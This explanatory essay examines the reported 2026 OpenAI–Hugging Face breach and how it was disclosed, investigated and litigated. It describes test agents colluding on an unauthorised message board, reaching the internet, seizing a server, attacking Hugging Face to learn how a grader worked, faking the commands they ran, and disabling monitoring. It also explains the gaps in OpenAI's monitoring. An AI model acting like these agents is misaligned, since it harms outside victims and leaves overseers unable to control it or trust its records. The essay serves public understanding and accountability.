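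OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach also changed. On 21 July it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. By the end of July it had found that its agents had reached more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections don't mean public reporting failed, as long as companies date them and don't quietly replace the old text. That seems right, because a company that waited until it was certain would have told the public nothing for weeks.

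### What readers could have known beforehand

Someone following the field closely could have expected this general kind of trouble. METR's May risk report had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey had also shown that it had no written duty to report serious incidents to outsiders.

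The public couldn't have known what OpenAI's monitoring left out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged bad behaviour in many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. The software didn't cover the hacking tests that led to the attack, and OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards for those tests that its customers' models have. A company can therefore say truthfully that it monitors its models while leaving out the tests where monitoring matters most, and someone scoring OpenAI's documents would probably have given it credit for monitoring.

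OpenAI's staff had more specific warnings, as its August reports disclosed:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up on a software server without permission, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June an alert led security staff to the same kind of activity during a hacking test. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
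- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the server, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board, although responders had linked the June alert to one. An honest public report by those leaders on 6 July could therefore have missed the most important fact. Disclosure rules usually assume that a company knows what its staff have seen, which wasn't true of OpenAI in this case.

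Even OpenAI's judgement of these warnings varied between two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post that they "should" have.

### What the August reports added

OpenAI faced calls within days for a fuller account of the attack. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of CSET, who wanted many more details so that others could learn from it. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

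Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, published a 91-page investigation. OpenAI's report covered the warnings, the company's response and its plans. It disclosed that the 19 July alert came from agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, which was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. If those agents had stopped a week earlier, OpenAI might have needed Hugging Face to work out who was responsible.

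In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they had read a research paper about the test and believed a grader would check how they got each answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly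 to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

In this investigation, Wijk and colleagues read the models' private reasoning and found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Nobody could have established this from Hugging Face's records, which show only what the agents did. The finding also corrected Fortune (2026), which wrote at the end of July that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

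OpenAI's blog post also said that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the system, so this result may overstate what its monitors would have caught in July.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning. The blog post and the outside investigation provide some of the models' reasoning but not the employees', so the public still doesn't know why the staff on call in June thought it was safe to let the test continue.

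### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators had unusually good material. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI paid for about $400,000 of AI use for the analysis.

OpenAI first planned for two days on site, but it invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The rest arrived for the third visit, after a broader search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators wrote that both return visits greatly improved their understanding and led them to revise the report. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the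 public would have received a less reliable report and might not have noticed.

The limits were also substantial:

- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions left out whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach went and how well OpenAI had responded.
- Almost all the data came from 7–13 July. The warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI were out of scope.
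- The investigators couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The report notes one such removal, of context about how the company had trained and used that model.
- The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation. It tended to accept the point of view of the agents in them. The investigators found no case of it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

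Readers of the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the authors but criticised the terms of the investigation. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this for serious AI incidents. The comparison is fair, because an air-crash investigation would be of limited use if investigators couldn't ask whether the airline had maintained the plane, and the investigators in August couldn't ask the equivalent question about OpenAI.

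### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees, in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke the law on unfair competition, partly by misleading people about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a large number of people.

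The alleged gap between words and conduct is central to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges the following:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges it did |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It missed or ignored signs for weeks, and learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face was attacked |
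| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | It kept testing despite evidence that they couldn't contain the models |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, and broke its own internal policies |

OpenAI has admitted many of the facts, including the reduced safeguards, the missed warnings and the unmonitored tests, so the parties are more likely to fight over what those facts mean. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI could answer that the agents used software flaws nobody had known about. The state could reply that OpenAI didn't need to know about a particular flaw to foresee the attack, because its staff had already seen agents get out in May and take over a server in early July. That reply is strong on the decision to restart testing but weaker as proof that OpenAI's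 earlier public statements were misleading, which depends on what the company said and knew at the time.

The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this is more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. The figure comes from OpenAI's own count, and IBTimes UK cautions that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Depending on the definition, an agent that opened a forbidden web page and a group of agents that broke into a hospital could each count as one loss of control.

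Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The Los Angeles Times dates his investigative subpoena to September and IBTimes UK dates it to October, though the complaint refers to more than one subpoena. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state alleges OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

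OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

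The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and as of 17 November no court had ruled on them. Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' problems wouldn't make OpenAI's statements about itself more accurate.

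The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The court orders would matter far more, and so might the litigation itself, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no voluntary report would include.

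The suit may also make companies less candid. Bonta built much of his case on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Kolt and colleagues warned of this danger, and the case illustrates it, since OpenAI could not have given the figure of 80 if it hadn't counted. But Bonta is also suing over information that OpenAI allegedly withheld, so a victory for the state would also make it legally risky for companies to stay silent.

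### What employees have revealed

Employees know about problems long before courts do, but have often had reasons to stay quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who didn't could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later proposed transparency rules with Dean Ball, was among those who refused to sign. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision on shares. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and released most former employees from the promise.

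That leak showed that some former employees stood to lose a great deal of money by speaking out. It did not reveal a dangerous model, but it gave outsiders who might have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no serious concerns a reason to doubt that reading.

Another dispute became public in October 2025, over subpoenas OpenAI had sent to Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, and to the Midas Project, which had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Both groups said OpenAI had demanded their communications with former OpenAI employees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit against Elon Musk and sought possible conflicts of interest.

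Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He also recalled the earlier dispute over confidentiality. He had no inside information about a hidden danger, and one person's fear is limited evidence about a whole company. Still, if someone that senior thought an objection could end his career, a junior engineer who knew something more damaging might well have kept quiet.

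California's complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a real risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. NPR reported that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. That claim is untested as well.

So far, employees' disclosures have revealed more about how companies treat critics than about what models do in tests. For example, a team saw agents misbehaving in May, but the public learned of this from OpenAI's own reports three months later, after the attack had made it impossible for the company to stay silent.

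### Why incident counts mislead

It's tempting to rank companies by their known incidents, which would currently make OpenAI look the worst by far. But the number of known incidents depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes, as well as on how its agents behave. Suppose Brackwater and a rival each have 50 real escapes in a year:

| | Brackwater | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Real escapes | 50 | 50 |
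| Share the company detects | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it publishes | 100% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 40 | 5 |

Brackwater appears eight times as dangerous, even though its agents escaped the same number of times, because it did much more to detect escapes. If it also ran ten times as many tests, its agents would be one-tenth as likely to escape in any one test.

The incidents people detect also differ from those they miss. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack on it, and an attack that large would have been hard to overlook. An agent that only reads a few files leaves far fewer traces, and a small organisation may have nobody looking for them. The public record therefore probably overrepresents conspicuous attacks on technically skilled victims.

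Agents can also alter the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. In principle, a company could search its records thoroughly and still miss an incident because its own model had altered them.

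A high count from tests doesn't show that customers face the same danger either. After the attack, OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT and found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If OpenAI's own figure is right, the 2026 incidents are better evidence about how companies run their experiments than about the products they sell.

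METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings. A shared definition of an incident would make counts easier to compare. It wouldn't reveal incidents that nobody noticed, but comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many were missed.

Suppose Brackwater has found 40 escapes, and outside researchers searching independently find 10, eight of which are on Brackwater's list. Brackwater caught 80% of the escapes the researchers found, so its 40 are probably about 80% of the total, which suggests around 50 escapes. The estimate would be too low if both searches mostly caught the same easy-to-notice incidents. It also requires Brackwater to share its list, because a total of 40 doesn't show which incidents overlap. For OpenAI, the public has the figure of more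 than 80, but California alleges that the company refused to hand over the details of the full list.
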